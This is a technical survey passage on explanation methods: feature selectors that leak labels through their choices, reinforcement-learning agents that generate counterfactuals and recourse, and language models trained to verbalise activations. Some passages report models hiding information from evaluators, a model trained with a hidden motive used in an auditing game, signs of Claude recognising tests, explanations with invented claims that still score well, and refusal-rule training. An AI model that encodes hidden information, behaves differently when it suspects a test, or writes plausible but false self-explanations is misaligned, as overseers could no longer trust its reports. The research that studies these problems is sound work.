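Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a general version in which a selector trained jointly with the predictor shows, at the optimum, at most one feature of any input. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the class and that there are no more classes than features. It also assumes that the selector samples yes or no independently for each feature, that the predictor can distinguish hidden features from shown ones, and that the penalty rises with each feature shown.

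The proof relies on counting the available masks. With D features, D + 1 masks show one feature or none, which is enough to give every class its own mask. The predictor can then predict perfectly, and showing a second feature would only add to the penalty. When the outcome is uncertain, masks can stand for probabilities instead. An image with 784 pixels has more than 300,000 masks that show at most two pixels, and each could represent a different probability.

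The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may not reach, but L2X came close on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its selector passed a single pixel per image to the predictor, which classified 96.0 percent of the test images correctly. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so nearly all the information must have come from the pixel's position.

A less obvious form of encoding hides features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan may best predict the risk of death if the troponin result is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector's choice between the scan and the X-ray already reveals the troponin result, so the selector can leave troponin out and avoid the penalty for including it. The explanation then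 omits a test that matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues prove in a second lemma that the joint objective favours leaving out such control-flow features whenever each branch relies on a different set of other features.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

Encoding works because the predictor learns only from masks that the selector chose. REAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues as a remedy, trains the predictor on random masks that hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. Applicants whose only visible feature is tenure are then no more likely to be approved than anyone else, so the predictor learns to give them a 25 percent chance of approval. The selector still maximises the same objective but no longer influences the predictor. In the table above, the selector that uses the tenure trick drops from best of the four to worst.

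Jethani and colleagues also use a predictor of this kind as an evaluator, which they call EVAL-X. They train it separately on random masks, give it the features an explainer selected and measure how often it predicts the right class. In their 2021 MNIST comparison, they tuned each selector to show as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8 percent achieved by a model that saw the whole image.

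| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X's result under EVAL-X is close to chance for ten digits. BASE-X is the most informative comparison because it uses REAL-X's training procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The 30-point gap between BASE-X and REAL-X therefore comes from the random subsets, not a better optimiser. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. INVASE seemed to have a different problem, since it selected much the same pixels for every digit.

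The control-flow experiment used three artificial datasets with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature for every input, while INVASE selected it for 38 to 47 percent and L2X for 24 to 62 percent. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, they made up 10.7 percent of its selections, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE.

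Evaluating REAL-X with EVAL-X could favor REAL-X, because its selector is trained against a predictor built in the same way. Jethani and colleagues checked this on the artificial data by training 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the eleven features. REAL-X still came first on all three datasets, so its lead there does not depend on EVAL-X's use of one network for all subsets.

They also tested the selectors on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0 percent of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0 percent of the time with the same selections. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the visible regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking alone is evidence that the selections are plausible,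 but not that they are faithful.

### Encoding that EVAL-X misses

Training on random subsets does not eliminate encoding. With a penalty of λ = 0.4 per feature, REAL-X's best selector for the loan model shows income and record for every applicant the model approves and nothing for those it refuses. With no features shown, the predictor gives refusal a probability of 75 percent. This lowers the log-likelihood by 0.29, which is less than the 0.4 penalty for showing the feature that caused the refusal. A blank explanation therefore always means refusal, although it shows no value that explains why.

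Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that EVAL-X could be fooled deliberately. They picked the ten words in each film review most strongly associated with the predicted label, using the model only to get that label. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7 percent, above the cutoff, so the selections were not flagged as encoding.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, explain such failures by defining encoding. An explanation encodes if the explainer's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. They call an evaluation a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to an explanation that encodes, and a strong detector if it ranks every explanation that encodes below every one that does not.

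Their proof that EVAL-X is only a weak detector uses a small example, which can also be described as a second lender. This lender's model uses income if the applicant's tenure is long and the repayment record if tenure is short. It gives a 90 percent chance of approval if that feature is good and 10 percent if it is bad. Each of the three features is good for half of the applicants, independently of the others.

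| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure and the feature considered | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the feature considered | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Income, for every applicant | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Nothing | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The EVAL-X score is the average log-likelihood of the decision given the values shown. The explanation in the second row encodes, because whether it shows income or the record reveals the tenure. EVAL-X correctly scores it below the first row, but also scores it above the third, which does not encode. If an explanation may contain only one feature, the first row is excluded and the highest-scoring explanation encodes.

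ROAR, which deletes the selected features and retrains a model on the rest, fails even as a weak detector. In the first two rows, the remaining features don't help predict the decision, so ROAR gives both explanations its best score.

REAL-X failed in this way when Puli and colleagues limited it to one selection. They built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. In every image, REAL-X selected the animal picture that gave the label and never the colour patch. In simulated data with the same structure, its selections matched the encoding pattern for at least 80 percent of inputs.

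Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and the explainer's choice of these features, given their values. It is zero for an explanation that does not encode. When the second lender's explanation shows a good income, the income alone implies a 70 percent chance of approval, but knowing that the explainer picked income raises the chance to 90 percent. For the second row, φ is 0.10, so with α = 20, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is about 2.0.

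Puli and colleagues prove that for any pair of explanations in which only one encodes, a large enough α ranks the two correctly. An explanation that doesn't encode never scores below a prediction made without any features, which scores −0.69 when two labels are equally common. A lower score is therefore a warning sign of encoding, even without a second explanation for comparison.

They used this threshold on Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. The model had to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap their two adjectives, which changed the one that described the film. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The score was −2.78.

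Estimating φ requires training additional networks, and a large α magnifies their errors, so a poor estimate can push an explanation without encoding below the threshold. A small α lets some encoding through. STRIPE-X also doesn't rank explanations by usefulness. It ranks showing nothing above showing only the feature considered, but a long-tenured applicant refused for insufficient income would surely rather be told "income" than nothing. STRIPE-X seems better suited to flagging a possible problem with an explainer than to choosing what to tell an applicant.

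### Selecting one feature at a time

Encoding is possible because the selector has access to features that it does not show. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a selector leaks no information if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Their definition is stricter than Puli and colleagues' because it also forbids selections that reveal the values of hidden features.

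Their method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by starting with no features visible and revealing them in steps. At each step the selector either stops or adds features, based only on those already shown, and it can never remove one. For the first loan model, it could show every applicant's record, stop if the record is blemished and otherwise add income, which averages 1.5 features. A selector with access to the whole application could average 1.25 by showing only income when the record is clean and the income insufficient, but that choice would give away information about the record.

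The sequence also shows how the prediction developed, from the record to the income. But SUWR must choose the first feature without any information about the input, so it has to start with the same feature for everyone or pick one at random. This choice is easy with three columns of loan data. In a photograph, where the object could be anywhere, SUWR may have to reveal several uninformative patches before it finds a useful one, and all of them stay in the explanation.

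## Reinforcement-learning agents that find counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant learns only which features mattered, even from a selector that leaks nothing. To learn what would have to change, the applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest version of the application that the model would approve. Several groups have trained reinforcement-learning agents to search for these explanations.

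Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, who named their agent ReLAX, look for the changed input x′ with the lowest value of

1[h(x′) = h(x)] + λ · d(x, x′)

Here h is the model's decision, d is the distance between the two inputs, and λ is the weight given to that distance. The first term is 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes. The search may alter only a limited number of features, and only those that a person can change, such as income but not race.

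Researchers judge the counterfactuals by three measures. Validity is the share that change the prediction as intended. Proximity is the distance from the original input, and sparsity is the number of features changed. Lower values are better for proximity and sparsity.

### Searching without a slope

If the model is a neural network, a search for a counterfactual can follow the gradient of the model's score towards approval. Random forests and models that return only a decision have no useful gradient.

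An applicant with long tenure but insufficient income and a blemished record scores 0.1 on the loan model. Improving income alone raises the score to 0.3, improving the record alone raises it to 0.2, and changing tenure has no effect. All three changes still end in refusal, so someone who sees only the decisions learns nothing from a first step. Improving both income and the record raises the score to 0.8.

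An agent can learn from the end of such a sequence that the first step was worth taking. But random search and genetic algorithms don't need slopes either, and with three yes/no features, trying all eight combinations would be easiest. The stronger argument for an agent is that it is an amortized explainer, so it does not have to start a new search for each applicant.

### How ReLAX learns

ReLAX's state is the current version of the input and a record of which features it has already changed. Each action has two parts: which feature to change, and by how much. The agent can change each feature only once, and the designer can restrict the direction, for example so that education can only rise. An episode ends when the model's decision changes. The reward for each step is

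[1 if the decision has changed, otherwise 0] − λ · (increase in distance from the original)

With λ = 0.1, improving the tenure applicant's income brings a reward of −0.1. Improving the record then brings 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, for a total of 0.8. If the agent unnecessarily changes tenure first, the rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the total falls to 0.7. The increases in distance add up to the whole distance, so the counterfactual that minimises the objective above earns the highest total reward.

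If λ were above 0.5, the penalty for the two necessary changes would exceed the reward of 1, and leaving the application unchanged would score better. Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off on sonar data, where a higher λ led to fewer changed features but lower validity.

The agent learns with P-DQN, a method for actions that combine a choice with a number. One network outputs a size of change for every feature. A second network, the value network, estimates the total reward that would follow from each change. The agent picks the feature with the highest estimate, though during training it occasionally picks one at random. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen change towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state.

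For the tenure applicant, improving the record once income is sufficient is worth 0.9. Starting with income is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and starting with tenure is worth −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. These figures ignore discounting, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. The network that proposes the sizes learns by following the slope of the value network, so the predictive model doesn't need to have a slope.

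Early in training, the agent rarely reaches an approval, so nearly all its rewards are small penalties for changing something, which teach it to change as little as possible. ReLAX counters this with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's predictions are poor for states it has rarely seen and improve with repetition, so its error can serve as the bonus. Another pair of networks measures the novelty of actions in the same way.

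ReLAX-Global uses one agent for all inputs. For each input, ReLAX-Local copies that agent and trains the copy further on artificial inputs near that input. On the sonar data, starting from the copy instead of from scratch cut the time from 1,132 to 500 seconds and raised validity from 80 to 90 percent. But training an agent for every input gives up much of the benefit of amortization.

### Checking ReLAX's claims against its tables

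In tests published in 2022, Chen and colleagues used four classification datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, sonar and wave data) and one of Boston house prices. They state that ReLAX beat all its competitors on every metric. Their own table of distances contradicts this:

| Data and model | ReLAX-Global | ReLAX-Local | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.63 |
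| Breast cancer, neural network | 5.92 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| Diabetes, boosted trees | 4.41 | 4.50 | 4.76 |
| Sonar, neural network | 7.32 | 7.66 | 7.36 |
| Wave, boosted trees | 5.93 | 6.02 | 6.60 |
| Wave, neural network | 6.38 | 6.50 | 6.41 |

LORE, which reads counterfactual rules off a local tree, produced closer counterfactuals than both agents for the neural network on the breast cancer dataset, and closer ones than ReLAX-Local for all three neural networks. Most of the differences are small.

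ReLAX did better on validity when the number of changed features was tightly limited. On the largest sonar network, with at most five changes, ReLAX-Local reached 90 percent and ReLAX-Global 76 percent, compared with 60 percent for LORE and 62 percent for GRACE, a method that uses the network's gradients. Chen and colleagues describe ReLAX as consistent whatever the size of the network. This is roughly true of ReLAX-Local, but ReLAX-Global fell from 90 percent on the smallest network to 76 percent on the largest, and LORE fell from 90 to 60 percent. They acknowledge that LORE can match or exceed ReLAX's validity when it is allowed to change more features.

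Including training, ReLAX-Global took 1,500 seconds to generate the counterfactuals and ReLAX-Local took 1,320. LORE took 2,100 seconds, and MACE, which turns the search into a series of logic problems, took 2,280. The advertised time saving of 42 percent is for ReLAX-Local compared with MACE. Compared with LORE, ReLAX-Global took 29 percent less time and ReLAX-Local 37 percent less.

### The whole change in one step

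Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, generate each counterfactual in one step instead of a sequence. They first train a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. A third network, the actor, receives the applicant's code, the model's current prediction, the desired prediction and a list of allowed changes. It outputs a new code, which the decoder turns into a complete counterfactual.

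A fourth network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, which is 1 if the model gives the desired prediction and 0 otherwise. The actor adjusts its output to raise the critic's prediction. It is also penalized for distance from the original, and penalized again if encoding the finished counterfactual gives a different code. The second penalty is meant to keep counterfactuals realistic.

Because each episode has only one step, the critic learns from observed rewards without estimating future ones, which makes training simpler and more stable. For the tenure applicant, the actor would propose sufficient income and a clean record together, so neither change has to seem worthwhile on its own.

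The list of allowed changes can differ for each person. For a numeric feature, it gives the permitted decrease and increase as shares of the feature's range. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60, the values 0 and 0.1 allow an applicant to become up to five years older but no younger. For a categorical feature, the list marks each permitted value. Training uses randomly drawn lists, so the actor doesn't need retraining when one applicant rules out further study and another rules out a new job. A final step ensures that the counterfactual contains only allowed changes.

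Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with five kinds of classifier. This table gives the averages for three of the datasets. "Random search" is a variant of DiCE (a 2020 method) that randomly changes more and more features. "Nearest case" returns the closest training case that has the desired prediction.

| Method | Validity: income | Validity: forest cover | Validity: spam | Numeric distance: income | Numeric distance: forest cover | Numeric distance: spam |
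|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | 98.6% | 86.8% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Random search | 99.9% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 1.76 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Nearest case | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| LORE | 18.1% | 15.2% | 9.5% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The distances cover only valid counterfactuals, and LORE's are low because it found these mainly for the easy cases. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because LORE ran with a tenth of its usual population of artificial cases to fit a limit of ten seconds per explanation.

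The trained actor produced valid counterfactuals less often than random search on all five datasets. It made smaller changes to numeric features on all four datasets that have them, but random search changed categorical features less. The actor's clearest advantage was speed. Once trained, it produced up to 1,000 counterfactuals within a few seconds.

### Steps that a person could take

A counterfactual describes an input that would change a model's decision, but not the steps to reach it. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, trained an agent, FastAR, whose sequence of actions serves as advice on how to reverse a decision. Such advice is known as algorithmic recourse.

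FastAR works in a simulated world with rules about which features can change. An applicant can change some features directly, such as income. Others, such as credit score, change only as a consequence of other changes, and some, such as birthplace, never change. The rules can involve chance. In one example, raising the applicant's education level moves them into the next age group half of the time.

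The agent loses points for each step, and loses more if it ends up far from any training case. It earns 100 points for reaching the desired decision. Until then, it earns the model's probability for the desired class, between 0 and 1, as a hint that it is getting closer. For the tenure applicant, this hint would make improving income worth trying first, because it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3. FastAR can also run without the hint when the model returns only a decision.

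Verma and colleagues compared FastAR with nine other methods. The most informative comparison is with a greedy search that always takes the step with the highest immediate reward:

| Data | FastAR, validity | Greedy, validity | Random search, validity | FastAR, seconds per case | Greedy, seconds per case | Random search, seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 97.3% | 49.8% | 100% | 0.07 | 4.59 | 0.17 |
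| Adult income | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 0.015 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Credit default | 99.9% | 65.1% | 100% | 0.051 | 4.67 | 0.39 |

On the income data, FastAR changed one feature per person on average, so there was little to plan and greedy search did nearly as well. On the two credit datasets, planning ahead clearly helped. Random search always found a counterfactual, but its counterfactuals were three to ten times as far from the nearest training case as FastAR's. The reported computation times don't include training FastAR.

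*SafeAR* (2023) criticises FastAR for minimising only the expected cost. Suppose one plan always takes two years, and another takes one year for nine people in ten and eleven years for the tenth. Both average two years, but many applicants would prefer the first.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) combines learning with search. Its method, FARE, uses a learned policy to guide a tree search through possible sequences of actions. A variant, EFARE, merges successful sequences into a graph and fits a small decision tree at each node to show why it recommends the next step.

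### An agent that explains graph models

In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to explain the predictions of models that take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The agent starts with no edges and adds one at a time. The reward for each edge is how much it raises the log-probability of the original prediction, multiplied by the probability the model gave that prediction on the full graph. The agent also gets 1 added to this reward if the edges chosen so far reproduce the prediction, or 1 subtracted if they don't.

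Because the reward depends on the edges already present, the agent can find edges that matter together. In one molecule, one nitrogen–oxygen bond gave a 72 percent probability of causing mutations, and two gave 95 percent. With a tenth of the edges, the agent's selections reproduced 98.6 percent of the predictions for molecules, compared with 86.8 percent for the best competing method. For discussion networks from Reddit, the figures were 47.2 and 30.0 percent. The paper's text gives an average of 0.901 for Reddit over all selection sizes, but its table gives 0.521.

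The agent took 0.68 seconds per molecule but 23.8 seconds per Reddit network, where it had about 600 edges to choose from. It sometimes built inputs unlike the training data. In a surfing scene, it first chose "surfboard on water" and then the unconnected "footprint on sand". Wang and colleagues suspect that such combinations explain a drop in accuracy as the selection grew.

This agent selects subgraphs, so it does not produce counterfactuals. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) points out that a selected subgraph has to preserve the original prediction rather than change it, and may contain more than is needed to do so. Reinforcement learning can also produce graph counterfactuals. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes MEG, which uses reinforcement learning to refine counterfactual explanations of predicted molecular properties step by step.

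### Newer agents and simpler searches

In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026) added the model's current prediction to the agent's state. Across seven datasets, validity rose from 88–99 percent to 95–100 percent.

Since an episode ends as soon as the prediction changes, this item stays the same throughout the search and only indicates which decision to reverse. That helps an agent that has to reverse decisions in both directions, but a lender that trains an agent only on refusals would probably gain nothing from it.

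Saleem and colleagues conclude that no approach dominates. ReLAX reached 100 percent validity on all seven datasets, and DiCE's random search reached it on all six where it ran. The new agent changed the fewest features on four datasets. Its counterfactuals were much closer to the original inputs than those of the other two methods on the credit-default data (0.02 against 0.10 and 0.15), but much further away on the heart-disease data (0.30 against 0.13 for both).

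Random search has matched or beaten the trained agents on validity in almost every test. A lender that needs only some valid counterfactual for a few applicants has little reason to train an agent. Training one is easier to justify when there are many applicants and the counterfactuals must be realistic, close to each applicant's current details, and limited to changes the rules allow.

Methods other than reinforcement learning can also amortize the search. In *PAR*, Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) train a generator to propose changes that are likely among accepted applicants. They estimate this likelihood with a probability model whose gradients can guide the training. They report valid, sparse and highly plausible counterfactuals, and better results than existing methods on widely used datasets.

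### What one valid point shows

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual with a single run. If the model approves the changed application, the statement "this application would be approved" is true of that model, with no approximation error from a surrogate. If validity is 97 percent, a lender that runs this check first can search again for the other 3 percent of applicants instead of giving them false advice.

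But the check covers only one point. Suppose an imperfectly trained agent recommends that the tenure applicant get sufficient income, a clean record and a new job. The model approves this version, so the explanation counts as valid, although it wrongly implies that long tenure was a problem. During training, only the 0.1 difference in reward discourages this mistake. Running the model three more times, with a different change undone each time, would show that the change in tenure was unnecessary.

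Even the best counterfactual leaves much of the model open. Imagine a second model that adds the 0.4 only when tenure is long as well:

score = 0.1 + 0.2·I + 0.1·R + 0.4·I·R·T

The tenure applicant gets the same counterfactual from both models: sufficient income and a clean record, with a score of 0.8. This happens even though the first model ignores tenure and the second requires it for approval.

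A prediction usually has more than one valid counterfactual. For a 40-year-old man with a master's degree whom a model classed as a high earner, Samoilescu and colleagues generated five versions that the model classed as low earners. In one he had dropped out of school and worked in a service job. In another he had a doctorate and worked 28 hours a week instead of 40. Someone who saw only the first would attribute the prediction to his education, or to his working hours if they saw only the second.

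A valid counterfactual may also describe an unlikely person. On the income data, Samoilescu and colleagues compared each method's set of counterfactuals for a high-income prediction with real cases that had that prediction. The discrepancy was 0.043 for their method and 0.013 for the nearest-case method, which can only return real people.

A change that alters the prediction doesn't necessarily alter the outcome. Chen and colleagues trained a model to classify countries by their risk of death from COVID-19, then used ReLAX to find changes that would alter the prediction for 16 high-risk countries. The suggestions included more nurses, less obesity, a smaller urban population and a lower general death rate. Chen and colleagues treat the fact that many countries adopted similar measures as confirmation, but it only makes the suggestions plausible. The model learned from differences between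 countries, which can't show that moving people out of cities would save lives.

### Advice that expires

Applicants need time to follow advice, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the tenure applicant clears the record and takes a better-paid job, which resets tenure to short. Under the original loan model, the new application would score 0.8 and be approved. If retraining has produced the second model above, the application scores 0.4 and the lender refuses it, even though the applicant has made every change listed in the explanation.

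*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, from 2021, presents a method for giving advice that still works after the model changes, without making the advice much harder to follow. Any such method has to assume what kind of change will occur. A safety margin in the score would not have helped here, because the counterfactual already scored 0.3 above the threshold. For some models, attributions that always point to a successful change must also differ sharply between nearly identical applicants, a limit discussed in the section on what cannot be guaranteed.

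People may also carry out the advice imperfectly. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) modelled such deviations and reported average invalidation rates for FastAR of 52 to 55 percent on German credit data and 68 to 77 percent on income data. On a third dataset, the rates were only 9 to 18 percent.

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same and the applicant follows it fully. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) considers lenders or employers that accept a fixed number of applicants. In its example, two of four applicants succeed, and the other two learn that they needed a score of 0.51. Both reach it and apply again, but a stronger newcomer takes one of the two places. The advice itself has raised the score needed, because the applicants who follow it compete for the same places.

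Their solution has two learned parts. One chooses a target score for the rejected applicants, and the other works out how each of them could reach it. The reward rises with the share of rejected applicants who manage to follow the advice and reapply, and with the share of those who are then accepted. It falls if the targets differ widely between people. A high target stays valid for longer but discourages more applicants, so the agent has to balance the two.

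Ceccon and colleagues report a substantially better balance than earlier methods. However, the applicants were simulated, with features drawn independently of one another and assumed rules for when people give up, so it is not yet known how well the learned targets would suit real applicants.

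## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write explanations

A lender can check a counterfactual by running its model once, but no single run can show whether reasons written by a language model are right. Nobody can score faithfulness directly, so researchers reward the language model for something they can measure: whether a network can rebuild the explained model's internal state from the text, whether a reader of the text can predict that model's behaviour, or whether the text helps people decide correctly.

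### Rebuilding an internal state from words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads them and outputs a list of numbers. The pair's score is the fraction of variance explained:

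1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose the loan model stored income and record as two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a description mentions only income, the reconstructor can recover income exactly, but its best guess for record is 0.5. The average squared error is 0.25 and the total variance is 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

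At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore began with a supervised warm start. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would be using at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

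Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is minus the squared error of the reconstruction. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards for their group more likely, and a penalty helps keep them readable. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression instead of reinforcement learning, because it has the true activation as its target.

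A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true. If the verbalizer always swapped "sufficient income" and "insufficient income", the reconstructor would learn the swap and the score would not change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information does not depend on the exact wording. But this test would not detect the income swap, because the altered descriptions would still make the same false statement.

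Other tests examine the meaning of the descriptions more directly. On five tasks where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. Accuracy on one classification task rose from 83 to 86 percent. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, which is causal evidence that the description had picked up something the model used.

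Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind the odd behaviour of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had the autoencoder and in under 3 percent when it did not.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description for the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test whether an individual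 claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the reward did little to remove them.

Anyone with the original text can catch such errors, but a description of something the model never wrote down is much harder to check. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. This suggests that the descriptions reflect a real difference, but it does not show that any particular description is correct.

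Independent researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much depends on the warm start. When they added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every one of Claude's guesses, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 updates, because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstruction. They then had Claude make deliberately false guesses. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normal one, but only 0.7 percent of its claims about the text were true. In the normal autoencoder, the share of true claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent after reinforcement learning.

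A few correct words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token scored 0.67. The reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether explanations are true. The autoencoder for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower score, 0.61, but its explanations are more accurate, with about 64 percent of claims about themes and 24 percent of claims about details correct.

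### Descriptions that leave out the cause

Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain a decision. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours of language models and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers changed the parameter names to a and b, it did so in 1 of 30.

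Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether a given edit would change a behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with the autoencoder's descriptions as well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 without the descriptions and 0.808 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when the descriptions were added. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but at least one stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Three of the autoencoder's creators co-wrote this study, which makes the negative result more credible.

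Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the autoencoder adds when researchers are looking for hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led Anthropic to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. One included the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six.

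Anthropic nevertheless used the autoencoder in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Its researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by independent methods before fully trusting it. This use seems sensible, because some invented details are acceptable when the descriptions serve as leads for further checks, though they would not be acceptable in a letter to a refused applicant.

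### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Another kind of reward compares the explanation with what the model does. A simulator, usually another language model, reads the explanation and predicts the model's output on a related input. Suppose the model approved the loan applicant but would have refused the same applicant with a blemished record. Given the explanation "Approved because income and record were both good", the simulator correctly predicts refusal for the blemished record, but given "Approved because income was sufficient", it wrongly predicts approval.

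Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward a language model when its description of itself matches its behaviour in a separate conversation. They began with a task that has exact answers, training a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases but telling it the biases of only 50. The reward for stating a coin's bias was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips. If the model had produced eight heads in ten flips, it would receive a reward of −5.0 for stating a bias of 0.8 and −6.9 for stating 0.5. They trained the model with this reward on 40 of the other coins and kept the last ten for testing. On those ten, the match between stated and actual bias, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

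They also had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, state rules for when it refuses requests. A panel of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks scored whether its responses followed these rules. Training on this score can change the stated rules, the responses or both.

Training that targeted the rules made them much more informative. Another model, Gemini, read the rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to them. Llama refused 92 percent of these requests, up from 36 percent before training. In a separate test, a simulator made 81 percent fewer errors with the trained rules than with no rules, but 9 percent more with the untrained rules.

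When training targeted the responses, the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent, but the rules now increased the simulator's errors by 29 percent. Such training may make a model safer, but it is not post-hoc explanation, which must leave the model unchanged. Even training that targeted the rules made these attempts somewhat less successful, despite a penalty meant to limit changes in behaviour.

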